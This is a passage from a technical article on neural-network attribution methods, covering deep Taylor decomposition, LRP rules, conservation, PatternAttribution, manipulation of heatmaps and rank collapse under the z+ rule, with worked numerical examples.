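A single expansion works for the example network. The nearest root to the input (2, 1) is (2, 0), where the output is 4 − 4 = 0. The gradient is (0, 5), so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 5, as with gradient × input. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues shows that a single expansion can give gradient × input for any ReLU network without biases. Shrinking all the inputs toward zero by the same factor shrinks the output by that factor and leaves the gradient unchanged, so the expansion can be made at a point just short of zero.

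For a large image classifier, this result inherits the gradient's noise, and a better root is hard to find. Searching for the nearest root requires evaluating the network repeatedly, and the search can get stuck because the problem is not convex.

In 2015 Montavon and colleagues tried the search on a small network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9. Their approximate root was the nearest image for which the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The relevances were mostly positive, but their sum fell far short of the output because a first-order expansion leaves out the effects of curvature. The search took too much computation to run on the large classifiers CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

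### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this search with a separate Taylor expansion for each neuron. It treats the relevance R_k of neuron k as a function of the activations a_j in the layer below, expands R_k around a root point where it is zero, and uses the terms as the shares R(j←k).

In the simplest case, a ReLU neuron's relevance equals its activation:

R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·w_jk + b_k).

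Such a neuron usually has infinitely many roots. To pick one, the method chooses a search direction v and moves the activations against it until the neuron's total reaches zero:

ã = a − t·v.

Each unit of t lowers the total by Σ_i v_i·w_ik, so the root is at t = R_k / Σ_i v_i·w_ik. Activation j has then moved by t·v_j, and the neuron's derivative with respect to it is w_jk. (At the root itself the ReLU has a kink, so the derivation uses the slope on the active side.) Multiplying the two gives the general rule:

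R(j←k) = (v_j·w_jk / Σ_i v_i·w_ik) · R_k.

The shares add up to R_k for every direction that leads to a root.

The shortest way to a root follows the weights, so v_j = w_jk. This gives the w² rule:

R(j←k) = (w_jk² / Σ_i w_ik²) · R_k.

In the example, h2 has weights of 2 and −3 and an activation of 1. Its nearest root is (24/13, 16/13), and the shares are 4/13 for x1 and 9/13 for x2. These shares depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every input that activates h2.

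The w² rule suits inputs that can take any real value. ReLU activations are never negative, but the nearest root may contain negative values. The z+ rule avoids this by lowering only the activations with positive weights, each in proportion to its size. For h2, this moves the input from (2, 1) to the root (1.5, 1), so x1 gets all of h2's relevance.

This search is certain to succeed only if the bias is zero or negative, because a positive bias can keep the total above zero even when all the activations with positive weights are zero. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short workshop paper, therefore gives the z+ rule for ReLU neurons with positive inputs and a negative bias. The 2017 tutorial recommends keeping biases at or below zero during training. For networks that already had positive biases, Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives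 a share of the relevance.

Pixels have a lowest value l_j and a highest value u_j, with zero somewhere in between. The box rule, which the original paper calls the zB rule, moves pixels with positive weights toward their lowest value and pixels with negative weights toward their highest. Write w⁺ for max(0, w) and w⁻ for min(0, w). Then

R(j←k) = (q_jk / Σ_i q_ik) · R_k, with q_jk = a_j·w_jk − l_j·w_jk⁺ − u_j·w_jk⁻.

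If x1 and x2 range from 0 to 3, the root for h2 is (1.8, 1.2) and the shares are 0.4 and 0.6. If they range from 0 to 2, the shares are 0.57 and 0.43, so the assumed range can change which input looks more important. Unlike LRP-0 and the z+ rule, this rule can assign relevance to a pixel with a value of zero.

Other LRP rules also fit the scheme. Moving all activations straight toward zero gives LRP-0, and lowering those with positive weights faster than the rest gives LRP-γ. LRP-ε moves in the same direction as LRP-0 but stops before the root, and the value that the neuron still has there is the relevance that the rule absorbs. For h2, with a relevance of 1, the results are:

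| Rule | Direction | Expansion point | Shares (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² rule | (2, −3) | (1.85, 1.23) | 0.31, 0.69 |
| z+ rule | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1) | 1, 0 |
| Box rule, range 0 to 3 | (2, −2) | (1.8, 1.2) | 0.4, 0.6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.6, −0.6 |
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 4, −3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2, −1.5 |

The first three rules never produce negative shares from positive relevance. Montavon and colleagues made this a requirement, calling a heatmap consistent if it conserves the score and contains no negative values. They note that ruling out negative values amounts to assuming that the model has no contradictory evidence. A consistent heatmap therefore can't show that h2 lowers the output in the example network.

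### Extending the result to deep networks

In a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on everything above it, so it no longer equals the neuron's activation. The theory deals with this by assuming that

R_k = a_k·c_k,

where c_k is positive and roughly constant. The relevance is then the output of a ReLU neuron with weights w_jk·c_k and bias b_k·c_k. The factor c_k cancels in the general rule, so the shares are the same as before.

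To repeat the step one layer down, the relevance there must have the same form. Under the z+ rule it is a_j·c_j, with

c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ · (a_k / Σ_i a_i·w_ik⁺) · c_k.

This factor is never negative. Samek and colleagues argued in 2016 that it is also roughly constant, because a_j affects it only through two nested sums, where a_j is one of many terms. The derivation therefore continues down to the first layer, provided every layer above it uses the z+ rule. The first layer can use the w² or box rule instead.

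In the example network, the z+ rule sends the whole output of 5 to h1, which has an activation of 3, so its factor is 5/3. Assuming that this factor is constant gives 3.33 for x1 and 1.67 for x2. But the relevance of h1 here always equals the output, which is 5·x2 near this input. If x1 rises to 2.1, h1 rises to 3.1 while its relevance stays at 5, so the factor falls to 1.61. Expanding the true function, 5·x2, at any root in this region gives 0 for x1 and 5 for x2. The credit that the z+ rule gives x1 therefore comes from assuming a constant factor.

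This network is an extreme case, since a single activation has much less influence on the factor in a wide layer. But the argument from nested sums is informal and does not bound the error. Small errors could also add up over many layers.

Montavon and colleagues also tried an alternative that doesn't need the assumption. They trained an extra model to predict the relevance of the neurons in a middle layer from the activations below, and decomposed its predictions. On a digit network with two layers of nonlinearity, the heatmaps were similar in quality to those from the constant-factor version. They used the constant-factor version for the large classifiers because it needs no extra training.

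Their other experiments partly support the rules. On the digit task, the w² rule's heatmaps were blurred and slightly misaligned with the digits. The box rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the digits completely and lined up with them. With the z+ rule in the upper layers and the box rule in the first, the heatmaps for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet looked much alike without tuning. The earlier LRP rules needed different settings for each network. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but made the heatmaps for GoogLeNet too sparse.

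However, the LRP heatmaps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The theory had produced stable settings, but it didn't explain why rules chosen by hand did better in these respects, and Montavon and colleagues left that question for future work.

### Sixt and Landgraf's objections

Many researchers have cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (November 2022), Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf of the Freie Universität Berlin examined whether it justifies that trust. They analysed the recursive expansion in its general form so that their results would not depend on any one propagation rule.

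Sixt and Landgraf's first result limits where the root points can be. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so its gradient is constant in each region. A first-order expansion is exact if the root is in the same region as the input, but outside that region the gradient may be completely different and the error is unbounded. They prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't relax this condition. At every layer, the root must stay within the linear region of the rest of the network above it. In the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so in a deep network they can be tiny.

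This also weakens the argument for negative biases, which Montavon and colleagues had used to guarantee a root at the origin. Suppose that every neuron in a layer has a bias of −1. When all inputs are zero, every neuron is off, so the output and the gradient are both zero. An expansion at the origin would therefore give every input zero relevance. The origin is in a different region from any input that activates the network.

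The second result concerns roots that stay fixed while the input moves within its region. In that case the whole recursion reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ∇f is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With a root at zero, where the relevance is also zero, this is gradient × input. Fixed roots are a natural choice, since one search would then serve for a whole region. But they bring back the abrupt changes of the gradient, which the method was supposed to avoid.

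The 2017 tutorial uses a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs to show that the z+ rule behaves more smoothly than gradient × input. At (1.01, 1), gradient × input assigns 1.01 and 0, and at (1, 1.01) it assigns 0 and 1.01. The z+ rule assigns 0.51 and 0.50 at the first point and 0.50 and 0.51 at the second. This smoothness is an advantage of the rule, but the theory doesn't require it, because a method whose roots jump at the boundary between two regions is just as valid a Taylor decomposition.

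The third result is that when roots move with the input, the relevance in one layer depends on how the roots in the layer above move. In the example, expanding the output at the fixed root (0, 0) gives h1 a relevance of 2·h1. Expanding it at (h2/2, h2), the root that the z+ rule uses, gives 2·h1 − h2. The −h2 term exists only because this root moves when h2 changes. Since the theory doesn't restrict this movement, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that someone could choose it to justify any explanation.

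Even for a single neuron, setting v_j = s_j / w_jk in the general rule gives any shares s_j that add up to 1, as long as none of the weights is zero. For example, the root (1.75, 1.17) splits the relevance of h2 equally. It is 0.30 away from the input (2, 1), whereas the root of the z+ rule is 0.50 away. Both roots have non-negative coordinates, so neither distance nor the range of the activations favours the z+ rule. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this freedom with Shapley values, which are the only attributions that satisfy a certain set of four axioms; deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

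Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the small linear regions, so a root could lie anywhere. But each further layer of the recursion would then add a higher-order derivative, up to order n in a network with n layers, and it is unclear how these derivatives would behave.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the roots fall in practice. They used a network with three ReLU layers, ten dimensions per layer, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the roots explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Points in the same region must have equal gradients, but equal gradients don't prove that two points are in the same region, so the test is lenient.

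For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots passed, and none of the tested rules reached the 100% that the theory requires. In 13.85% of the LRP-γ cases, the network had exactly the same output at the root as at the original input, so the root can't explain that output.

One untrained network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the roots fall outside the input's region in trained networks, or how much this degrades the heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in larger networks because they have more regions, but they did not measure this.

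### What the theory still contributes

These results undermine the claim that deep Taylor decomposition justifies the LRP rules, because an argument that could support any heatmap gives no reason to believe a particular one. The constant-factor assumption selects the z+ rule's heatmaps over those of the exact recursion, but it can be badly wrong, as the example network shows. The theory also did not predict that using the z+ rule throughout can make heatmaps nearly independent of the explained class.

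Deep Taylor decomposition remains useful for organising the rules. The search direction puts LRP-0, LRP-γ, the z+ rule and the box rule into one formula and shows what each rule compares the input with. It also explains why pixels need a different rule from hidden activations and why positive biases cause problems. None of this requires the roots to lie in the right linear region of the whole network.

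Researchers have continued to use deep Taylor decomposition in this way. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) notes that some rules designed heuristically also follow from Taylor expansions. Researchers have also used Taylor expansions to derive rules for new kinds of layer, including normalisation layers and the softmax in transformers. These rules still need to be validated in tests, because the derivation depends on the point chosen for the expansion.

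Other work tries to find better roots. PatternAttribution learns them from data. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still describes deep Taylor decomposition as the primary foundation of many explanation methods, but accepts that its roots can fall outside the region where the network is linear. The paper treats the choice of root as an optimisation problem. Any such method needs a criterion for a good root, which the Taylor expansion alone doesn't supply.

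LRP's developers had not relied on the theory alone either. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend the deep Taylor rules as a default. If these rules produce unsatisfactory heatmaps, the tutorial suggests trying a larger set of rules and choosing among them by pixel flipping, which removes the most relevant features first and measures how fast the score falls. Their 2019 overview of LRP recommends combining LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ, and asking the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand.

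## Whether conserving relevance makes an explanation faithful

Conservation means that the relevances of all the input features add up to the explained score. This is exact only if every neuron passes on everything it receives. Under LRP-0 in a ReLU network, the biases take part of the relevance, and the inputs are left with

Σ_i R_i = f(x) − Σ_k b_k·c_k,

where the second sum runs over the output neuron and all active hidden neurons, and c_k is the derivative of the output with respect to neuron k's activation. For max(0, x − 10) at x = 11, this leaves x with eleven times the output. LRP-ε also absorbs some relevance at every neuron, so conservation requires a negligible ε, as Ancona and colleagues point out.

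DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also conserve a total, which is the difference between the model's scores for the input and a reference input. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, these methods and LRP differ in how they distribute the total. Conservation is therefore not a reason to prefer one of them over the others.

### One equation for thousands of pixels

Conservation alone cannot determine an explanation, because many sets of relevances have the same sum. In the example network, LRP-0 assigns relevances of 0 and 5, and the z+ rule assigns 3.33 and 1.67. Both pairs sum to the score of 5, as does an arbitrary choice of 5 and 0. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 relevances, one per pixel, and conservation gives only one equation to constrain them.

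Accurate statements about a network can also violate conservation. In the example network, removing one input lowers the output by 3 and removing the other lowers it by 5. Both numbers are correct, but they add up to 8 rather than the 5 that conservation requires. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature is not enough to describe effects that depend on several features at once.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. They studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the relevances sum to the output's difference from a reference value. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's relevance depends only on its own function. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients have both properties.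 For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, relevances from such methods are not guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output reacts to small changes in that feature at all.

A case with one input shows why. Compare

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1).

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. With a reference of 0, a complete method must assign x a relevance of 2 for both functions at x = 2, even though raising x slightly from there increases f and decreases g. Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss LRP by name, but this example applies to DeepLIFT and any other method whose relevances sum to the change in output from a reference.

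*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* interprets positive relevance as a feature pushing the prediction higher. That reasonably describes the feature's share in the current prediction, but it doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the prediction further. The plain gradient correctly gives the effect of very small changes, and for larger ones Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs.

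### What a conserved total is good for

Conservation gives relevance the same unit as the model's output. If the logit is 5 and a pixel has a relevance of 3, the pixel is assigned 3 units of the logit, and a relevance of −3 elsewhere would cancel it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) considers this especially desirable when people use the score itself rather than only the top-ranked class, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums.

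Scores with a common unit can also be added across features and examples. Samek and colleagues did this for a model that predicts the strength of concrete, sorting the samples into three clusters and summing the relevance of age separately from that of the ingredients. Age mostly lowered the predicted strength, while the ingredients raised it in one cluster. The pooled values still account for the model's total output.

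A wrong total can reveal a faulty rule, as the total of 15 from LRP-αβ did in the example network. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) traced a conservation failure in transformers to rules that ignored the relevance of the embeddings that encode each word's position. But the z+ rule can conserve the score and still give credit to an input that has no effect, so a correct total doesn't mean that the rule is correct.

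### Signal, noise and PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, argue that LRP gives the wrong explanation even for a linear model. Suppose that one sensor measures a signal plus noise, and a second sensor measures only the noise:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

If x1 is a signal plus noise and x2 is the same noise alone, the model y = x1 − x2 recovers the signal. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. LRP-0 assigns 4 to x1 and −3 to x2. These sum to the output, so relevance is conserved, but x2 contains no signal, and 3 of the 4 assigned to x1 comes from noise. If the noise rises to 30, the relevances become 31 and −30, although the signal and the output stay the same.

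The weights also depend on the noise. If the second sensor picked up the noise at half strength, x2 would need a weight of −2, even though the signal had not changed. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from the weights alone which part of the input carries the signal. In a deep network, the noise cancels during the forward pass but not during the backward pass, which they say causes the speckle in LRP-0 heatmaps.

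The z+ rule assigns 1 to x1 and 0 to x2 in this example only because x1's contribution is positive and x2's is negative. If the noise is −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and their contributions are −2 and 3. The rule shares relevance only among positive contributions, so it then assigns all of it to x2.

Their solution, PatternAttribution, learns from data how each input varies with a neuron's output y:

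p_i = cov(x_i, y) / var(y).

Input i then receives the fraction w_i·p_i of the neuron's relevance. In the example, x1 rises by 1 when the signal rises by 1, and x2 is unrelated to the signal, so the pattern is (1, 0) and the relevances are 1 and 0. The fractions always sum to 1, so this rule conserves relevance at each neuron too. In deep Taylor decomposition, the rule corresponds to expanding around the root point (3, 3), the input with the signal removed. For ReLU neurons, Kindermans and colleagues estimate a separate pattern from the inputs that activate the neuron.

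They tested this on VGG-16, with patterns estimated from half of the ImageNet training images. They replaced 9 by 9 patches with their average colour, starting with the most relevant, and measured how fast the class probability fell. The ReLU version of the patterns made it fall fastest, by a large margin. The simple covariance version, which solves the two-sensor example exactly, did worse than LRP-0 and beat only a random order, so success on the linear model is a poor predictor of performance on a deep network.

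The example itself is also open to an objection, because the model does use x2. Setting x2 to zero would raise the output from 1 to 4, which matches x2's relevance of −3. An engineer who saw PatternAttribution's zero could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the second sensor. Kindermans and colleagues themselves distinguish the function, which extracts the output, from the signal it extracts. The relevances 4 and −3 are better for learning what the output depends on, and 1 and 0 for learning where the signal is in the data. Both explanations sum to 1, so conservation is no reason to prefer either.

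### Equivalent networks with different heatmaps

Sundararajan and colleagues propose another requirement, implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, they should also get the same explanation. Their counterexample to LRP and DeepLIFT uses these two networks:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The totals inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both outputs are zero. At the input (3, 1) both networks return 1. The relevances, worked out by hand with a reference of (0, 0) where the method needs one, are:

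| Method | f (x1, x2) | g (x1, x2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP-0, biases get no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP-0, biases keep their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |

DeepLIFT gives different contributions for f and g because the two networks subtract the 1 in different places. In f, the sum entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but the output rises only from 0 to 1, so Rescale halves the contributions of both inputs. In g, the subtraction affects only x1, reducing its contribution from 3 to 2.

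LRP-0 explains the two networks differently only if the rule divides all the relevance among the inputs. If the biases keep their share, LRP-0 equals gradient × input. The gradient depends only on the function, so the two networks get the same explanation, but the inputs' relevances sum to 2 instead of 1. In this example, then, forcing LRP-0 to conserve the score over the inputs makes it depend on the implementation. Integrated gradients satisfies both requirements, conservation and independence from the implementation.

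These requirements together still leave a choice of method. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that if linearity and zero relevance for any feature the function ignores are also required, only path methods always satisfy all four requirements. Path methods add up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. Integrated gradients uses the straight path, but averages over several paths also satisfy the requirements, and one such average gives the Shapley values. For the example network with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0 and 5, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 3.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement and call the choice somewhat subjective.

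The z+ rule can fail much more severely. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* describes a grid of images in which each classifier is connected to only one image. The paper adds a layer with two neurons that collect activations from the disconnected images and cancel each other in the next layer. The output stays the same, but the z+ rule passes relevance back only through the positive neuron, so nearly all the relevance goes to images that cannot affect the output.

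This network is artificial, so the result doesn't show how often training produces anything similar. Milder cases arise in ordinary networks. Batch normalisation causes some, and Pahde and colleagues address these with canonization. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that relevance in a transformer can depend on the order in which the network multiplies three numbers. Someone studying a network's internal mechanism might want different explanations for f and g. But a heatmap shows only the inputs, which affect the output in the same way in both networks.

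### Changing the heatmap without changing the output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed heatmaps almost at will while barely changing the image or the output. They took the heatmap of one image as a target and searched for a slightly altered version x′ of another image x that minimised

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + λ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

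Here h is the heatmap, g is the network's output, and λ sets how strongly the search must preserve that output. In one case, a photograph of a dog ended up with the heatmap of a photograph of a cat.

In one study, researchers attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, including PatternAttribution and LRP with the z+ rule and the box rule, using 100 images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Checking conservation would not have revealed the attack, because their LRP starts with a relevance of 1 for every image, so the heatmaps before and after the attack have the same total. The z+ rule's smoothness didn't prevent the attack either. A rule can be stable under random noise and still be vulnerable to a search that adjusts thousands of pixels together.

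Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the network. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient in a very different direction. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Replacing the ReLU with the softplus function

(1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

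rounds off the kinks, and more so for smaller β. They prove that the gradient's direction then changes by at most β·C times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the weights. The proof doesn't cover LRP, but their experiments suggest that something similar holds for it.

Their remedy is to compute the heatmap on a copy of the network that uses softplus activations with a β of about 1, leaving the classifier unchanged. This recovered the original heatmaps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed heatmaps were less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes instead of one. The drawback is that the heatmap comes from a slightly different network than the one that made the prediction.

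Smoothing also assumes that no one has trained the model to give misleading explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can manipulate explanations by retraining the model instead of altering the image. Real data fill only a small part of the input space, and the model's outputs there don't determine its gradient in directions that lead away from the data. For example, if x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, the models y = x1 and y = x2 make the same predictions. LRP-0 assigns all the relevance to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second, so a developer could make a model appear not to use a sensitive feature. Both explanations conserve the score and are correct for their own model.

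A later paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), argues that suitable training can make gradient-based explanations more robust without changing the model's architecture. It notes that replacing activation functions can reduce a model's performance, and that explicit penalties on curvature are hard to scale.

Conservation is evidence that a method has accounted for the whole score and that its relevances are in the score's units, but not that the relevance reached the right inputs. Researchers have to test that separately, as *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* does by masking genes and measuring the effect on the model.

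## Why positive-only rules stop depending on the class

Sixt and colleagues used the z+ rule to explain two VGG-16 scores for the same photograph, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles Spaniel". The two heatmaps were almost identical.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had seen the same problem in three image classifiers. They used the z+ rule, with the box rule in the first layer. For each image, they explained each of the three highest-scoring classes, and then ten classes together, drawn at random from the top hundred. All four heatmaps looked nearly the same. When a photograph contained a zebra and an elephant, the explanations for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals.

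### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for a closely related fault. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and recomputes the heatmap after each step. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on the weights replaced so far. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

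The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomised, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed. Gradient × input was harder to judge. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the relevances were no longer related to the original ones. The outline came from multiplying by the image, so a viewer could not tell a trained network from a partly random one just by looking at the heatmaps.

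*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data and the task. But there is also a mathematical reason to expect the z+ rule to fail the test.

### How the layers erase the difference

In each layer, LRP multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix. Each column holds the fractions of one upper neuron's relevance that go to the lower neurons. If the rule conserves relevance, every column sums to 1, which is how *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) defines a conserving method. Under the z+ rule, the fractions are also never negative.

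Suppose that a layer has two neurons above and two below, and that its matrix has the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Suppose also that several layers in a row have this same matrix. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.300 |
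| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.002 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so after k layers it is 0.3 to the power k. Both classes approach the same pattern, (0.571, 0.429).

A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has rank 1. It produces the same pattern from any incoming relevance, and only the size and sign of the total can vary. Two classes with logits of 8 and 5 would get the same heatmap at different strengths, and software usually removes that difference by rescaling heatmaps for display. The gradual loss of differences between class heatmaps is called rank collapse. It doesn't violate conservation, because the total relevance is preserved.

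Different photographs still get different heatmaps, because the z+ rule computes its fractions from the activations, which depend on the input. But the upper layers' weights and the choice of class no longer affect the pattern.

The hidden layer of the example network shows how much the rule matters. If two sets of relevances for h1 and h2 have the same total, the layer multiplies the difference between them by the gap between the fractions that h1 and h2 send to x1:

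| Rule | h1 to x1 | h2 to x1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.83 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| z+ rule | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under the z+ rule, all fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. Under LRP-0, h2 passes down large shares of opposite sign, which preserve the difference between classes but make the heatmaps noisier. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap for VGG-16 by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

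Sixt and colleagues proved that rank collapse can also occur when the matrices differ from one another or are not square. If a matrix has no negative entries, its columns can be pictured as arrows that all point into the same quadrant. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces mixtures of these arrows, which lie between the originals, so the widest angle between two arrows can never grow. The theorem establishes that this angle shrinks to zero if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The w² and box rules also produce non-negative matrices, so the result covers the rules that deep Taylor decomposition originally recommended.

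The theorem concerns an infinite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated a finite number by multiplying random matrices with the same numbers of channels as VGG-16. They treated its 3 by 3 filters as single points. The angles between the columns of the non-negative matrices shrank exponentially, and after seven multiplications the columns were indistinguishable at normal computer precision.

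Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if their neurons share no inputs, as is the case for neurons in distant parts of a convolutional layer. Relevance from these neurons mixes only after it has passed back through enough layers for their input regions to overlap. The collapse is therefore local at first, with each region of the image converging to its own fixed pattern.

Gu and colleagues had proposed a different cause. They pointed out that relevance can flow only through active ReLUs and the winners of max-pooling, which are the same whichever class is explained. Sixt and colleagues reject this because LRP-0 sends relevance through the same neurons and winners but doesn't collapse.

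### Measuring the collapse

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a small CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two dense layers. They used 200 validation images.

The first test measured how similar the heatmap for the correct class was to the heatmap for a random class. It used SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The collapsing methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

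The second was the weight-randomisation test. For VGG-16, the methods fell into the same two groups, and the collapsing methods gave similar heatmaps even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed every sign in a z+ heatmap, because it made the explained logit negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each new heatmap with both the original and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

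The third test measured the collapse directly. They replaced the relevances at an upper layer with one set of random numbers, then with another, and passed both sets down. At each layer they computed the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is 1 if the sets have the same pattern. Five random sets per image gave 1,000 paths.

The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 was a partial exception, collapsing less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its heatmaps were noisier. The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 collapsed even though it allows negative shares, so a few negative entries are not enough to prevent the collapse.

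PatternAttribution also collapsed, though more slowly. Its fractions can be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the method must collapse. But they found that one direction dominated its matrices more strongly than it dominated the network's plain weights.

The collapse worsens with depth but does not require a very deep network. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the median similarity under the z+ rule was already within a millionth of 1.

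Heatmaps for different classes can have low similarity without separating the classes usefully. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared VGG-16 heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" by eye and found that LRP-0 highlighted the same areas for both. The LRP-0 heatmaps do change with the class, but noise makes the change hard to see.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why so few people had noticed the fault. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Most images in the standard collections show only one kind of object, so an explanation that highlights every object looks right. They add that the fault may not matter much for some uses, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

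### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but one can become the other between layers. Positive relevance in a lower layer can come from positive relevance above through a positive weight, or from negative relevance above through a negative weight.

To test whether this exchange was the reason, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In their altered version, positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. This leaves two separate chains of matrices. The positive chain is non-negative, like the z+ rule's. In the negative chain, multiplying two matrices without positive entries gives a matrix without negative entries, so that chain should collapse too. As predicted, the altered version collapsed, and it was among the fastest to do so. (On ResNet-50, numerical errors spoiled its results in the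 layers nearest the input.)

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT heatmaps change when the weights are randomised. This is a minimal requirement, since a method that returned new random numbers every time would also meet it. The result shows that DeepLIFT uses the upper layers, but it doesn't show that DeepLIFT uses them correctly.

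### Subtracting a second heatmap

Gu and colleagues tried to restore the dependence on the class by subtracting what the classes have in common. Their contrastive LRP computes one heatmap for the explained class and a second for its opposite, then keeps only the positive part of the difference:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_opposite).

In one version, the opposite of "zebra" is all the other classes, with zebra's score divided equally among them. In the other, the opposite is the zebra neuron with the signs of its weights reversed. Both heatmaps start from the same score, so under a conserving rule they have the same total, and one can be subtracted from the other without rescaling.

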